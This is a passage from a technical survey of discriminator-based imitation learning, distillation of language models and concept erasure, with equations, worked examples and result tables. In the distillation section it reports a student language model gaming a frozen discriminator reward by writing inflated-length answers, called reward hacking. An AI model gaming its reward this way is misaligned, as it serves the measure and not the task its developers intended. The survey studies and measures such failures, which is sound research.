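| Gain from lifting, if lighting were equal | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| Gain from lifting, in a dark frame | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Gain from brightness, with the block lifted | 3.65 | 2.30 |

The gain from lifting should fall as the agent improves, because less remains to correct. At 70 per cent, however, the lighting cue has cut that gain to a fifth of what it would otherwise be. Brightness changes the reward six times as much as lifting does at first, and 48 times as much later. Even if the agent lifted the block as often as the expert, the discriminator would still be right 90 per cent of the time.

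Żołna and colleagues point out that image generation is less exposed to this problem. A GAN's generator controls every pixel, so it can remove any cue that distinguishes its images from real ones, but an agent cannot change the lamps or a block's position at the start of the episode.

### Constraining sets and early stopping

Żołna and colleagues' method, TRAIL, adds examples of what the discriminator should ignore. The examples form two constraining sets, one of expert frames and one of agent frames, chosen so that they can be distinguished only by spurious features. If the discriminator separates the two sets, it must be using a spurious feature, which the designer doesn't have to name.

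For N expert frames s_E and N agent frames s_A, the ordinary GAIL discriminator maximises

G(s_E, s_A) = Σᵢ [log D(s_E,ᵢ) + log(1 − D(s_A,ᵢ))].

The TRAIL discriminator also receives frames ŝ_E and ŝ_A from the constraining sets, and maximises

G(s_E, s_A) − 1[accuracy ≥ ½] G(ŝ_E, ŝ_A).

The bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is the average of the share of expert frames in the constraining batch with D of at least ½ and the share of agent frames in that batch with D below ½. If the discriminator correctly classifies 9 of 10 expert frames and 7 of 10 agent frames, its accuracy is 0.8. Because this is above ½, the second term applies the usual loss in reverse, and training pushes the discriminator to unlearn whatever it used to tell the expert frames from the agent frames. Once accuracy drops below ½, the term is zero.

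Without this condition, the discriminator could keep raising its score by swapping its predictions for the two sets while still using the spurious cue, as can happen with gradient reversal.

One way to collect the two sets is to run a random policy in both the expert's and the agent's setting, since its purposeless movements contain no information about the task. A simpler way is to take the first frames of each episode, before the expert or agent has done much. Żołna and colleagues use the first 10 frames for every task, which is one second on one of their robots and half a second on the other. In tests on two tasks, anything from 1 to 20 frames worked well, and performance gradually declined beyond that, presumably because later frames show the start of the task. Early frames miss differences that appear only later in an episode, and Żołna and colleagues concede that suitable sets may be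 hard or impossible to build when such differences change over time.

TRAIL also ends the agent's training episodes early. When an agent succeeds, its frames look like the expert's, which pushes the discriminator towards using irrelevant details to tell them apart. Ending episodes before success becomes common keeps successful frames rare in the agent's data, so the discriminator can still use success to identify the expert. In the lifting example, this would keep the agent's share of lifted frames near 10 per cent instead of 70. TRAIL restarts an episode when the discriminator's score has exceeded the episode's median for 10 steps in a row. Stopping at a fixed step could also work very well, but results depended heavily on the step chosen, and no single step suited every task.

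Stadie and colleagues used a separate classifier with gradient reversal to keep viewpoint out of the discriminator's features. Żołna and colleagues report, without giving figures, that this did not adequately prevent spurious associations in their robot tasks, possibly because their own demonstrations contain only successes. A classifier that separates expert frames from agent frames then also separates good behaviour from bad, and reversing its gradient removes both kinds of information. Stadie and colleagues avoided this problem by recording failures in the expert's domain, and constraining sets avoid it because they consist of frames in which the task has hardly begun.

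### Lifting a block among distractors

Żołna and colleagues tested TRAIL on two simulated robot arms. For each task, human operators recorded 100 demonstrations by steering the arm with a hand controller. The discriminator received single frames without actions. Each episode lasted 200 steps, and the agent scored one point for each step at which the task was complete. The researchers used these points only to evaluate the trained agents.

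"Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning" compares TRAIL with ordinary GAIL, GAIL with early stopping, and behavioural cloning. On four tasks that involved lifting, stacking and inserting objects, with no deliberately added spurious cue, TRAIL matched the human operators every time. Ordinary GAIL failed. GAIL with early stopping did better, but it always performed worse than TRAIL and failed completely on insertion. Behavioural cloning partly solved the lifting task and none of the others.

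The clearest evidence comes from a lifting task with two extra blocks, one blue and one green, that the robot could ignore. The table gives the best average reward, out of 200, within 12 hours of training. GAIL with early stopping is TRAIL without the constraining sets. Augmentation means random changes to the images, such as altered brightness, cropping, rotation and noise.

| Task | Method | With augmentation | Without augmentation |
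|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | GAIL with early stopping | about 165 | about 115 |
| Lifting | TRAIL | about 155 | about 165 |
| Lifting with distractors | GAIL with early stopping | about 30 | about 5 |
| Lifting with distractors | TRAIL | about 180 | about 10 |

Adding the two blocks cut GAIL's reward from about 165 to 30 but did not harm TRAIL's performance. Żołna and colleagues explain that the GAIL discriminator had memorised the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations. It could then recognise an expert episode perfectly without checking whether the robot had lifted anything. General regularisation cannot prevent this, because the discriminator must locate the red block to judge the lift, and the same ability lets it locate the other two. Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply a network's output can change, still failed when distractors were present.

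To test the explanation, they started the agent's training episodes from block positions in the demonstrations, so the discriminator could no longer use the positions to tell the agent from the expert. GAIL with early stopping then did much better, even though the evaluation still used new positions. They also recorded 25 more demonstrations that were not used in training. The GAIL discriminator's output approached 1 for the demonstrations it had trained on but fell below 0.5 for the new ones, so it classified real expert behaviour as the agent's. The TRAIL discriminator gave similar scores to both sets.

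Held-out demonstrations expose memorised positions because memorisation is a form of overfitting. A difference in the robot's appearance is harder to catch. In another test, Żołna and colleagues made the gripper light in one set of recordings and dark in the other, to imitate the wear and scratches that accumulate on a real robot. A held-out test would not reveal this difference, because new demonstrations with the same gripper would still look like the expert's. The performance of GAIL with early stopping declined in this test despite augmentation, while TRAIL did better than the human operators. With both the changed gripper and the distractors, GAIL learned almost nothing. TRAIL took longer than before but overtook behavioural cloning, and early frames worked about as well as frames from a random policy.

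Constraining sets were not enough on their own. Without augmentation, TRAIL's reward on the task with distractors fell from about 180 to 10. A discriminator with only 100 demonstrations can probably memorise later frames too, which the constraining sets do not prevent.

A final experiment shows why good results on an easy task are weak evidence of a good discriminator. Żołna and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a fixed rule that gave every expert frame a reward of 1 and every agent frame 0, as a discriminator would if it relied entirely on a perfect spurious cue. On the plain lifting task, the agent still reached roughly half of TRAIL's reward, presumably because it also trained on stored demonstrations, which had a reward of 1. With distractors, its average reward was below 5.

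### A penalty on cues that vary between settings

Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, need no constraining sets. They assume that the training data come from several settings, for example several experts, and that a genuine sign of expert behaviour means the same in each of them. They add a penalty, taken from a method called invariant risk minimisation, to the discriminator's loss:

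penalty = (slope of the loss Lₑ with respect to w, at w = 1)².

Here w is a number that multiplies the discriminator's score, and Lₑ is the loss in setting e. If the slope is zero, the discriminator's confidence is already right for that setting; otherwise, making the score larger or smaller would lower the loss there.

Suppose the discriminator uses only brightness, with a score of k for a bright frame and −k for a dark one. Brightness identifies the source of a frame correctly 90 per cent of the time in one setting and 60 per cent in the other. In a setting with accuracy p, the slope is k(σ(k) − p), where σ converts the score into a probability. Over both settings, the best discriminator is 75 per cent confident, so k = log 3 = 1.10. The slopes are −0.165 and +0.165, and their squares add up to 0.054. With a penalty weight of 50, which Ovinnikov and Buhmann use for their robots, this adds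 2.7 to the loss. Ignoring brightness removes the penalty and raises the rest of the loss only from 1.12 to 1.39, so the discriminator does better by nearly ignoring the cue. A feature that was 75 per cent accurate in both settings would incur no penalty.

The calculation depends on treating the settings separately. If the two sets of data are averaged together, the slopes cancel and the penalty at k = log 3 is zero. Ovinnikov and Buhmann write that their method doesn't need the settings to be specified explicitly, only data that come from several of them. It's therefore unclear how much the penalty acts on spurious cues in their experiments, and how much it simply makes the discriminator less confident.

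They also count stored rollouts from earlier versions of the agent as different settings, which creates another difficulty. In the lifting example, the share of frames with the block lifted rises from 10 to 70 per cent as the agent improves, so lifting goes from being a strong sign of the expert to a weak one. The penalty would therefore discourage the discriminator from using lifting, but not from using a gripper of the wrong colour, which separates the agent from the expert equally well throughout.

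Ovinnikov and Buhmann first test the penalty on a two-dimensional navigation task with 10 expert recordings, in which the experts pass through different intermediate points. They tried four penalty weights with four numbers of discriminator updates per round, for GAIL and for its variant adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). The penalised version beat the unpenalised one in 16 of the 32 combinations, although they describe the penalty's effect as consistently positive. When the best of the four weights is chosen for each method and number of updates, the penalised version wins seven of the eight comparisons, but choosing the best of four favours the penalty. The exception was GAIL with two updates, where the unpenalised version scored −22,320 and the best penalised one −27,169.

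The results on simulated robots are stronger. The table shows the rewards for GAIL when the policy trains with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses stored rollouts. The gradient penalty is an established way to regularise discriminators that does not take settings into account.

| Robot | No penalty | Gradient penalty | Invariance penalty | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,163 | 3,292 | 4,291 | 4,304 |
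| HalfCheetah | 942 | 1,983 | 2,353 | 9,019 |
| Hopper | 3,080 | 2,819 | 3,316 | 1,710 |
| Walker2d | 3,129 | 3,076 | 3,705 | 3,985 |

The invariance penalty had the highest average in 15 of 16 comparisons, counting those with a second training algorithm and with AIRL. The gradient penalty did better in the other, on HalfCheetah, by 4,118 to 2,788. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between results. The experiment shows that the invariance penalty helps GAIL and AIRL, but not that it helps by removing spurious cues, because these robots had no known ones. Ovinnikov and Buhmann leave images, where TRAIL's problems arose, to future work.

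### Discriminators that train language models

Since 2025, researchers have used the same kind of reward to train one language model to imitate another. In distillation, a smaller student model learns from a stronger teacher. Companies often provide only the teacher's text, not its probabilities for each word, so the student is usually trained by behavioural cloning on the teacher's answers. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) instead let the student write its own answers and train a discriminator to tell them from the teacher's.

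The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an added output that gives each answer a score D. For a prompt x with teacher answer y_T and student answer y_S, its loss is

−log σ(D(x, y_T) − D(x, y_S)),

which is low when the teacher's answer scores higher. The student writes eight answers to each prompt, and reinforcement learning makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so the topic cannot give the student away, just as the block positions could not in Żołna and colleagues' control. Length and style still can.

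Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove that an optimal discriminator gives answer y to prompt x a score of log(τ(y | x)/q(y | x)) plus a constant for each prompt, where τ and q are the answer's probabilities under the teacher and the student. Suppose 60 per cent of the teacher's answers are long but only 40 per cent of the student's. If nothing else differs, a long answer scores log(0.6/0.4) − log(0.4/0.6) = 0.81 more than a short one. When the student reaches 60 per cent, an updated discriminator no longer favours length, and at 70 per cent it favours short answers by 0.44. A discriminator that stopped training when the student was at 40 per cent would still score long answers 0.81 higher, even if the student wrote only long answers.

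Ye and colleagues trained a discriminator against a fixed student, then froze it and used it as the reward for a new student. After about 300 steps, the new student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens (words and word fragments), while the teacher averaged 329 on the main test set. They report no sign of this reward hacking over thousands of steps when the discriminator kept training alongside the student.

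The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, and the training data were its answers to about 200,000 prompts from a public collection of chats. Student and discriminator first trained on these answers for one pass through the data, followed by two adversarial passes. Another model, GPT-4o, scored the results against its own reference answers, with 50 meaning equal quality. On the main test set, the teacher scored 51.7 and the students did as follows:

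| Student | Score before | Score, cloned | Score, adversarial | Length before | Length, cloned | Length, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 339 | 318 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 345 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 322 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 334 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 329 | 320 | 395 |

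Adversarial training gave every student a higher score than cloning did. When people compared the two versions of three of the students, they preferred the adversarial version more than half the time in almost every pairing. But the adversarial students' answers were 13 to 33 per cent longer than the teacher's, while the cloned students' answers were within about 3 per cent of the teacher's length. Ye and colleagues say their method keeps the student's original length. That is roughly true on some of the other test sets, but on this one all five students' answers became longer. A discriminator that made full use of length would have corrected this difference from the teacher.

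Ye and colleagues also considered length when choosing which results to report. From each training run, they chose the version with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose length was "within an acceptable range", so some unreported versions may have drifted further in length. The instructions to GPT-4o list level of detail as a factor to consider, which could favour longer answers.

Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call the effect "strong length inflation" in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*. Their figures for the 3B Qwen model repeat those of Ye and colleagues, but they add a 1.5B model, whose answers grew from 318 to 396 tokens. They trace a weakness of the method to the discriminator's loss. For a given average score, this loss is lowest when all the student's answers to a prompt score the same. Reinforcement learning then divides the small remaining differences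 by their own spread, which turns them into full-sized rewards. A slight preference for longer answers could therefore have a large effect, although Cui and colleagues did not test whether length was the cause.

Their remedy keeps the scores for each prompt spread out and enlarges the clearer differences between them. Length isn't part of the remedy, yet the 3B student's answers fell to 328 tokens and its score from another judge, a large Qwen model, rose from 48.4 to 50.2, so the extra length wasn't necessary for a good score. Cui and colleagues also tested the 1.5B model on mathematics problems with checkable answers, where long or polished writing doesn't raise the score. It solved 46.4 per cent before distillation, 39.8 after cloning, 44.0 after ordinary adversarial training and 49.6 with their remedy. Ordinary adversarial training had improved the model's chat scores but made it slightly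 worse at mathematics.

A related weakness is that when a fault disappears from the student's latest answers, it also disappears from the discriminator's training, so the student can return to it without penalty. Ma and colleagues address this by filling half of each discriminator batch with student answers from roughly the last 16 steps. This raised average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points over the ordinary method, with two students and three judges. In one run of the ordinary method, the discriminator still identified the teacher's answer 89 per cent of the time on average. *TAD* (2026), which trains robot policies with a similar reward, notes that a student may simply start far from its teacher, so such accuracy does not by itself reveal a superficial cue.

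Comparing discriminators with different inputs can narrow down the cue. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (Hasan, 2026) proposes training one discriminator on prompts alone, one on answers alone and one on both. The prompt-only discriminator should do no better than chance. If the answer-only discriminator succeeds, it must be using features that are recognisable without the prompt, such as length, formatting or style. Hasan applied tests of this kind to cloned students. Cloning raised the similarity in meaning between a Qwen student's answers and its teacher's from 0.79 to 0.86, on a scale where 1 is identical. A separate language model, shown both answers to a prompt, picked out the teacher's about 66 per cent of the time before cloning and 58 per cent afterwards. The remaining differences were most visible on prompts about style and format, reworded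 prompts and technical questions.

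## What an adversary's failure shows about the features

An adversary can do no better than chance at predicting the cue even when the features still contain it. This can happen if the adversary is too weak to extract the cue, or if the encoder keeps changing before the adversary can learn.

### A weak adversary overstates the removal

An adversary's average log loss ℓ is the conditional entropy H(z | e) plus a gap g, which is zero only for the best possible predictor. A designer can measure ℓ but not g. Using ℓ as if it were the conditional entropy gives an estimate of the information left in the features:

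H(z) − ℓ = I(e; z) − g ≤ I(e; z).

This estimate can be far too low, but only sampling error can make it too high. Training the encoder makes the problem worse because the encoder learns to raise ℓ, either by removing information about the cue or by rearranging it so that the adversary can no longer decode it. Both count equally in the objective.

Suppose throttle and braking are equally common as the driver's previous action, and a feature is 0 after throttle and +1 or −1, equally often, after braking. A linear adversary's output depends only on a weighted sum of the features, and this feature averages 0 after both actions, so the adversary does best by always outputting 0.5. Its loss is then 0.69, and the estimated information is zero. But the feature identifies the previous action perfectly, and an action head with one hidden layer can recover that action by taking the feature's absolute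 value.

An adversary that minimises squared error, as in Wen and colleagues' method, can miss information however large its network is. Suppose the previous steering command was −1, 0 or 1, with frequencies of ¼, ½ and ¼, and a feature shows whether the driver was steering but not in which direction. The best prediction is 0 whatever the feature's value, so the average squared error is 0.5 with or without the feature, but the feature contains 0.69 nats of information about the command. The same problems arise when the adversary also receives the expert's current action, and H(z | e, a) then replaces H(z | e).

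### Fresh classifiers after training

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, measured how much demographic information adversarial training leaves in the features. They trained text classifiers to predict whether a Twitter message was positive or negative, and whether it mentioned another user. They used gradient reversal to try to keep the writer's race, gender or age group out of the features. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, to predict the same attribute from its features. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and was trained on the same messages. They balanced the tasks and attributes, so guessing would be right half the time.

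For sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy after 50 passes through the data was 49.0 per cent, which looks like complete removal. The attacker reached 56.0 per cent. The other combinations show the same pattern:

| Task and attribute | Attacker, no adversary in training | Attacker, after adversarial training | Task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
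| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

Adversarial training cut leakage, measured as accuracy above chance, by 59 per cent in the first row but by only 16 per cent for gender.

The attacker and adversary had the same architecture, so a lack of capacity cannot explain the difference. A more likely reason is that the encoder kept changing the features the adversary was learning from, whereas the attacker's features stayed fixed. Elazar and Goldberg also ruled out that the encoder had cleaned only the messages it trained on. Attackers trained on 90 per cent of those messages and tested on the rest were still 8 to 14 points above chance. On 166,000 messages that the encoder had never processed, the attacker for sentiment and race did better than before, at 59.7 per cent.

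Leakage can be concentrated in a few cases even when an attacker's overall accuracy is only 56 per cent. When Elazar and Goldberg repeated the sentiment experiment ten times, at least nine of the ten attackers agreed on 946 messages, and they were right about 776 of them, or 82 per cent. A driving policy could similarly leak little on average but a lot at the few moments when the driver switches pedals.

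Stronger adversaries helped only in some cases. Enlarging the adversary's hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000 did not help for sentiment and race. For gender, the largest adversary reduced the attacker's advantage over chance from 8.5 to 5.4 points, but for age the best size was 500 units. Raising the weight λ reduced leakage for gender and age, but at λ = 5 the sentiment classifier did no better than guessing. Training five adversaries at once lowered the attacker's accuracy on sentiment and race to 54.8 per cent, but with ten the main task no longer trained. Elazar and Goldberg conclude that the adversary's score during training "cannot be trusted" and that it must be checked with a separately trained attacker, as Wen and colleagues later did for Hopper.

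A newly trained attacker is a better check, but it has the same limitation because its loss is also at least H(z | e). Its success proves that e still contains information about z, but it can fail even when that information is there.

### Damage to features the task needs

An adversary can also fail because the encoder has removed information that the policy needs. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, trace this to classifiers for unwanted cues, which can come to rely on task features as well as the cue's own features when the cue and the task label are correlated. They prove that this can happen even if the cue's own features would give perfect accuracy, because adding the task features separates the most difficult examples by a wider margin.

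Removing whatever such a classifier uses then damages performance on the task. Null-space projection, for example, trains a linear classifier for the cue and deletes the direction it relies on. If the classifier learned the direction 0.6t + 0.8c, where t is a task feature and c is a feature of the cue, the deletion leaves 0.8t − 0.6c. Two examples with t = 0.5, one with c = 1 and the other with c = −1, now have values of −0.2 and 1.0. A task classifier that had ignored the cue gave both the same answer before the projection and gives them opposite answers afterwards. With only two features, a second projection in a different direction would delete everything.

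Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers they had trained not to use the cue, so a good removal method should have left them unchanged. On MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts the other, and the cue was the presence of negation words such as "never". Repeated projection reduced the classifier to random guessing at every nonzero level of correlation between cue and label that they tried, but not when the two were uncorrelated.

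Adversarial training can also fail in the opposite way, by leaving the cue in use. Kumar and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an encoder that still uses the cue can give the adversary the same accuracy as one that doesn't, while being better for the main task. A driving example shows how. Let u be the reading of a traffic light, +1 for green and −1 for red, which glare weakens to ±0.2. Let v be the previous action, +1 for throttle and −1 for braking. Suppose that in every recorded frame with glare, the driver happened to repeat the previous action. An encoder that ignores the cue outputs u, while one that still uses it outputs u + 0.5v.

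On the recordings, both encoders' outputs always have the correct sign, so an adversary that guesses the previous action from the sign alone is equally accurate with either. But the smallest output is 0.2 in size for the clean encoder and 0.5 for the second, so training for a wide margin favours the second. If the light turns green in glare during a rollout while the car is braking, the second encoder outputs 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and the car stays where it is.

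This result depends on a restricted adversary. An adversary that could also use the size of the output would recover the previous action in this example. The theorem assumes a fixed encoder followed by linear layers, so it does not show that every adversary must fail. Kumar and colleagues therefore also ran experiments with complete language models, where these restrictions don't apply.

To measure use of the cue, they compare accuracy on the minority of examples where the usual correlation between cue and label is broken:

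spuriousness = |1 − accuracy of the classifier / accuracy of a clean classifier|.

For a cloned driver, these would be the steps at which the expert's action changes. If a clean policy is right at 90 per cent of those steps and the tested policy at 30 per cent, the score is 0.67. Adversarial training lowered the score on MultiNLI but left it well above zero, and it did not lower the score significantly on two Twitter datasets. On a synthetic dataset, the score was zero after ordinary training but above zero after adversarial training. When Kumar and colleagues applied adversarial training to a clean MultiNLI classifier, the classifier began to use negation words.

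The adversary's accuracy is hard to interpret when the task label is correlated with the cue. If the two match 80 per cent of the time, the adversary can predict the cue with 80 per cent accuracy from the task features alone, even after perfect removal. Accuracy that stops falling at 80 per cent could therefore mean that removal succeeded or that the cue is still there. Giving the adversary the expert's current action addresses this ambiguity, but these experiments did not test such an adversary.

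### What concept erasure can guarantee

Concept erasure removes a chosen variable from features a network has already learned. Research on it has produced exact results about what different kinds of removal achieve.

LEACE, a method from 2023, guarantees that no linear predictor can recover the cue from the data LEACE was fitted on. A linear predictor can beat a constant guess only if the average features differ between values of the cue, and LEACE makes these averages equal while changing the features as little as possible. A non-linear predictor may still recover the cue, as with the feature that is 0 after throttle and ±1 after braking. LEACE would leave that feature unchanged because its averages are already equal.

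The guarantee also becomes a problem when the cue is correlated with the task. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that linear removal cannot succeed both overall and within each task label unless it also removes the linear signal for the task. The driver who repeats an action 90 per cent of the time shows why. For any linear score of the features, let m_T and m_B be its averages when the driver is currently pressing the throttle and braking. If removal has succeeded within each current action, these averages do not depend on the previous action. The overall average is then 0.9m_T + 0.1m_B after throttle and 0.1m_T + 0.9m_B after braking, a difference of 0.8(m_T − m_B). Removal succeeds overall only if this difference is zero, which requires m_T = m_B, and a linear action head can then no longer tell when to brake.

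A designer therefore has to choose which kind of removal to aim for. He et al. distinguish imputation, which is what the task label already reveals about the cue, from conditional leakage, which is what the features reveal beyond that. The target-conditioned adversary penalises only conditional leakage. They measure leakage as the probability that an attacker ranks a random example with the cue above a random example without it. For the driver, an attacker who sees only the current action reaches 0.9. If an attacker who sees only the features exceeds 0.9, that proves conditional leakage, but a lower result does not rule it out.

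Their chest X-ray experiment shows how an overall test can mislead. The task was to diagnose a collapsed lung, and the cue was a chest tube, which doctors often use to treat it. After LEACE, an attacker predicted the tube less well from the features than from the diagnosis alone, so the features seemed safe. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the attacker could still detect the tube. Conditional leakage also persisted after LEACE in all four image models that He and colleagues tested on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces. A version of LEACE that equalises the feature averages within each diagnosis recovered most of the lost linear accuracy on the X-rays and kept conditional leakage within a preset margin of LEACE's. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) likewise finds that low linear leakage overall does not generally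 mean low leakage once the task label is known.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) instead keeps the overall linear guarantee while trying to preserve the task signal. He and colleagues' theorem implies that some linear leakage within task labels must then remain whenever task and cue are correlated.

Non-linear removal has weaker guarantees. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested earlier methods on text, including an adversarial one, and reported results for the most accurate of several non-linear attackers. Even with the best earlier method, the attacker scored 12 to 14 points above chance on language models fine-tuned for the task, and 8 to 12 points above chance on frozen models. Their own method brought the attackers close to chance but reduced task accuracy somewhat.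 The reduction was larger when they made the cue more strongly correlated with the task, as the previous action is in most demonstrations.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, prove that the cue can be removed completely without other losses under two conditions. The features must be independent of the cue, and a decoder given both the features and the cue must be able to reconstruct the original input exactly. They note that real training may not reach either condition. The proof also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the cue. This assumption fails for the driver, because the state of the light is worth keeping and is correlated with the previous action.

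*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) also shows a limit on how much information any method can keep. If features Z contain no information about a cue A, their information about the original data X is at most H(X | A). If X consists of the driver's previous and current actions, it contains 1.469 bits, of which at most 0.469 can remain once all information about the previous action is removed. This is the same limit found earlier for an adversary that does not receive the current action.

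### Past Action Leakage Regularization

In Past Action Leakage Regularization, Seo and colleagues keep the aim of the target-conditioned adversary but replace the adversary with a formula. They first define what should be absent. Write âₜ for the policy's action and aₜ for the expert's. There is no harmful leakage if

âₜ ⊥ aₜ₋₁ | aₜ,

which means that once the expert's current action is known, the policy's action gives no further information about the expert's previous one. A policy that copies violates this condition. If the driver is pressing the throttle and the policy brakes, the driver must have been braking a step earlier. A policy that misreads the light at random moments satisfies the condition, because its errors are unrelated to what the driver did before.

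The condition concerns actions, but training penalises features. The theorem that connects the two follows from writing the same quantity in two ways:

I(aₜ₋₁; eₜ, âₜ | aₜ) = I(aₜ₋₁; eₜ | aₜ) + I(aₜ₋₁; âₜ | eₜ, aₜ)

I(aₜ₋₁; eₜ, âₜ | aₜ) = I(aₜ₋₁; âₜ | aₜ) + I(aₜ₋₁; eₜ | âₜ, aₜ).

The last term of the first line is zero because the action head computes its action from the features alone. The last term of the second line cannot be negative. The surplus information in the action is therefore at most the surplus in the features. The surplus in the features can be larger, since they can contain information that the head does not use.

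Penalising the action directly would thus be a milder requirement, but in Seo and colleagues' tests on simulated robots, it scored lower than penalising the features in all six settings with Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. On Walker2d with two observations, for example, it scored 58.5 against 79.8. On Ant, neither version clearly improved on ordinary cloning.

They make three objections to the adversary. First, it gives a lower bound on the leakage, but training that lowers a quantity should use an upper bound, so training must keep improving the adversary while it improves the encoder. Second, the adversary is another network to train and tune. Third, squared error relies on a Gaussian assumption, which fails in the steering command example. A neural estimator of mutual information avoids the Gaussian assumption but not the other two problems.

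Their replacement is the Hilbert–Schmidt conditional independence criterion (HSCIC). It uses kernels, which are functions that measure how similar two values are. The Gaussian kernel exp(−d²/2σ²), for instance, is 1 for identical values and approaches 0 as their distance d grows. For each value a of the expert's current action, the criterion compares the actual distribution of features and previous actions with the one that would hold if they were independent:

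HSCIC(a) = ‖μ(eₜ, aₜ₋₁ | a) − μ(eₜ | a) ⊗ μ(aₜ₋₁ | a)‖².

Here μ is the average of the kernel functions centred on the samples, and ⊗ combines two such averages as if the variables were independent. With suitable kernels, the average of HSCIC over all current actions is zero only if the features and the previous action are independent given the current one. Continuous actions rarely repeat exactly, so the estimator uses a regression to give more weight to samples with similar current actions. The encoder can minimize the resulting closed-form expression directly, in batches of 1,024 samples, without a second network.

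Such a measure detects patterns that a linear adversary misses. For the feature that is 0 after throttle and ±1 after braking, the unconditional version of the measure is 0.017 when σ = 1 and the two actions are coded as 0 and 1. It would be 0 if the feature were independent of the action.

But the measure depends on the feature's scale. If a feature is +1 after throttle and −1 after braking, the unconditional measure is 0.085. If the encoder shrinks the feature to ±0.01, the measure falls to 0.00002, although the feature contains as much information as before and the action head can multiply it by 100. Simai and colleagues note that kernel measures of this family depend on the chosen width, while mutual information does not change when features are rescaled. Seo and colleagues fixed the width σ at 1 for every task, so an encoder could in principle lower the penalty by shrinking the cue instead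 of removing it, much as it could evade an adversary.

### Scores and remaining leakage

The kernel penalty had a higher average score than the 2020 adversarial method in all nine settings. The table adds its results to the scores given earlier, with standard errors over five training runs:

| Task | Observations | Cloning | Adversarial method | Kernel penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2 | 32.5 ± 2.9 | 31.9 ± 2.5 | 42.0 ± 2.4 |
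| Hopper | 4 | 47.7 ± 3.4 | 36.9 ± 2.4 | 58.4 ± 2.8 |
| Walker2d | 2 | 53.0 ± 2.7 | 63.1 ± 2.7 | 79.8 ± 2.3 |
| Walker2d | 4 | 63.2 ± 6.3 | 81.9 ± 3.3 | 83.4 ± 5.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 2 | 74.1 ± 2.3 | 78.2 ± 2.8 | 86.4 ± 1.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | 68.4 ± 2.6 | 69.9 ± 2.6 | 79.1 ± 4.3 |
| Ant | 2 | 56.3 ± 3.5 | 51.1 ± 2.2 | 59.6 ± 3.0 |
| Ant | 4 | 64.4 ± 1.8 | 57.7 ± 1.3 | 64.6 ± 2.5 |
| CARLA lane-following | 3 | 52.5 ± 6.2 | 57.1 ± 3.1 | 72.9 ± 2.6 |

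The kernel penalty beats the adversarial method by only 1.5 points on Walker2d with four observations, well within the error. On Ant, it beats the adversarial method mainly because that method did worse than ordinary cloning. Its gains over cloning there are 3.3 and 0.2 points. In a second CARLA task, driving through a town, no method did meaningfully better than a random policy. Seo and colleagues suggest that the data were the cause, since about 60,000 of the 100,000 samples paired identical observations with different actions.

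They also tested an information bottleneck without any penalty on the previous action. In the 2020 experiments, the bottleneck alone had produced all of the improvement on HalfCheetah and most of it on Ant. Here, with two observations and the stronger of two weights, it scored 73.8 on HalfCheetah, against 74.1 for cloning, and 59.5 on Ant, against 56.3 for cloning.

It is less clear that lower leakage explains the higher scores. The kernel method had the lowest leakage in all eight robot settings, as measured on held-out recordings by HSCIC between the policies' actions and the expert's previous ones. But the reductions relative to cloning were between 0.1 and 2.9 per cent, and the method is trained to lower the same kind of measure. Seo and colleagues therefore also estimated the conditional mutual information with a neural network. By this estimate, leakage fell in six of the eight settings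 but rose slightly, from 0.269 to 0.271, on Walker2d with two observations, where the score improved most. The largest fall, from 0.158 to 0.137, was on Ant with two observations, where the score hardly changed. These estimates are noisy because each is the difference between two others, but they do not support a simple link between leakage and score.

The estimated mutual information was higher for the adversarial method than for ordinary cloning in seven of the eight settings. If the estimates are right, the adversary in this implementation mostly failed to remove the surplus information it was trained against, which fits the method's weak results.

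Seo and colleagues found a correlation of −0.81 between leakage and score across ordinary cloned policies trained on 1,000 to 100,000 samples. More data could both reduce leakage and improve the policy in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that leakage lowers the score. In another experiment, on Walker2d, leakage kept falling as they raised the weight of the kernel penalty, but the weight with the least leakage did not give the best score.

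### Information and causal use

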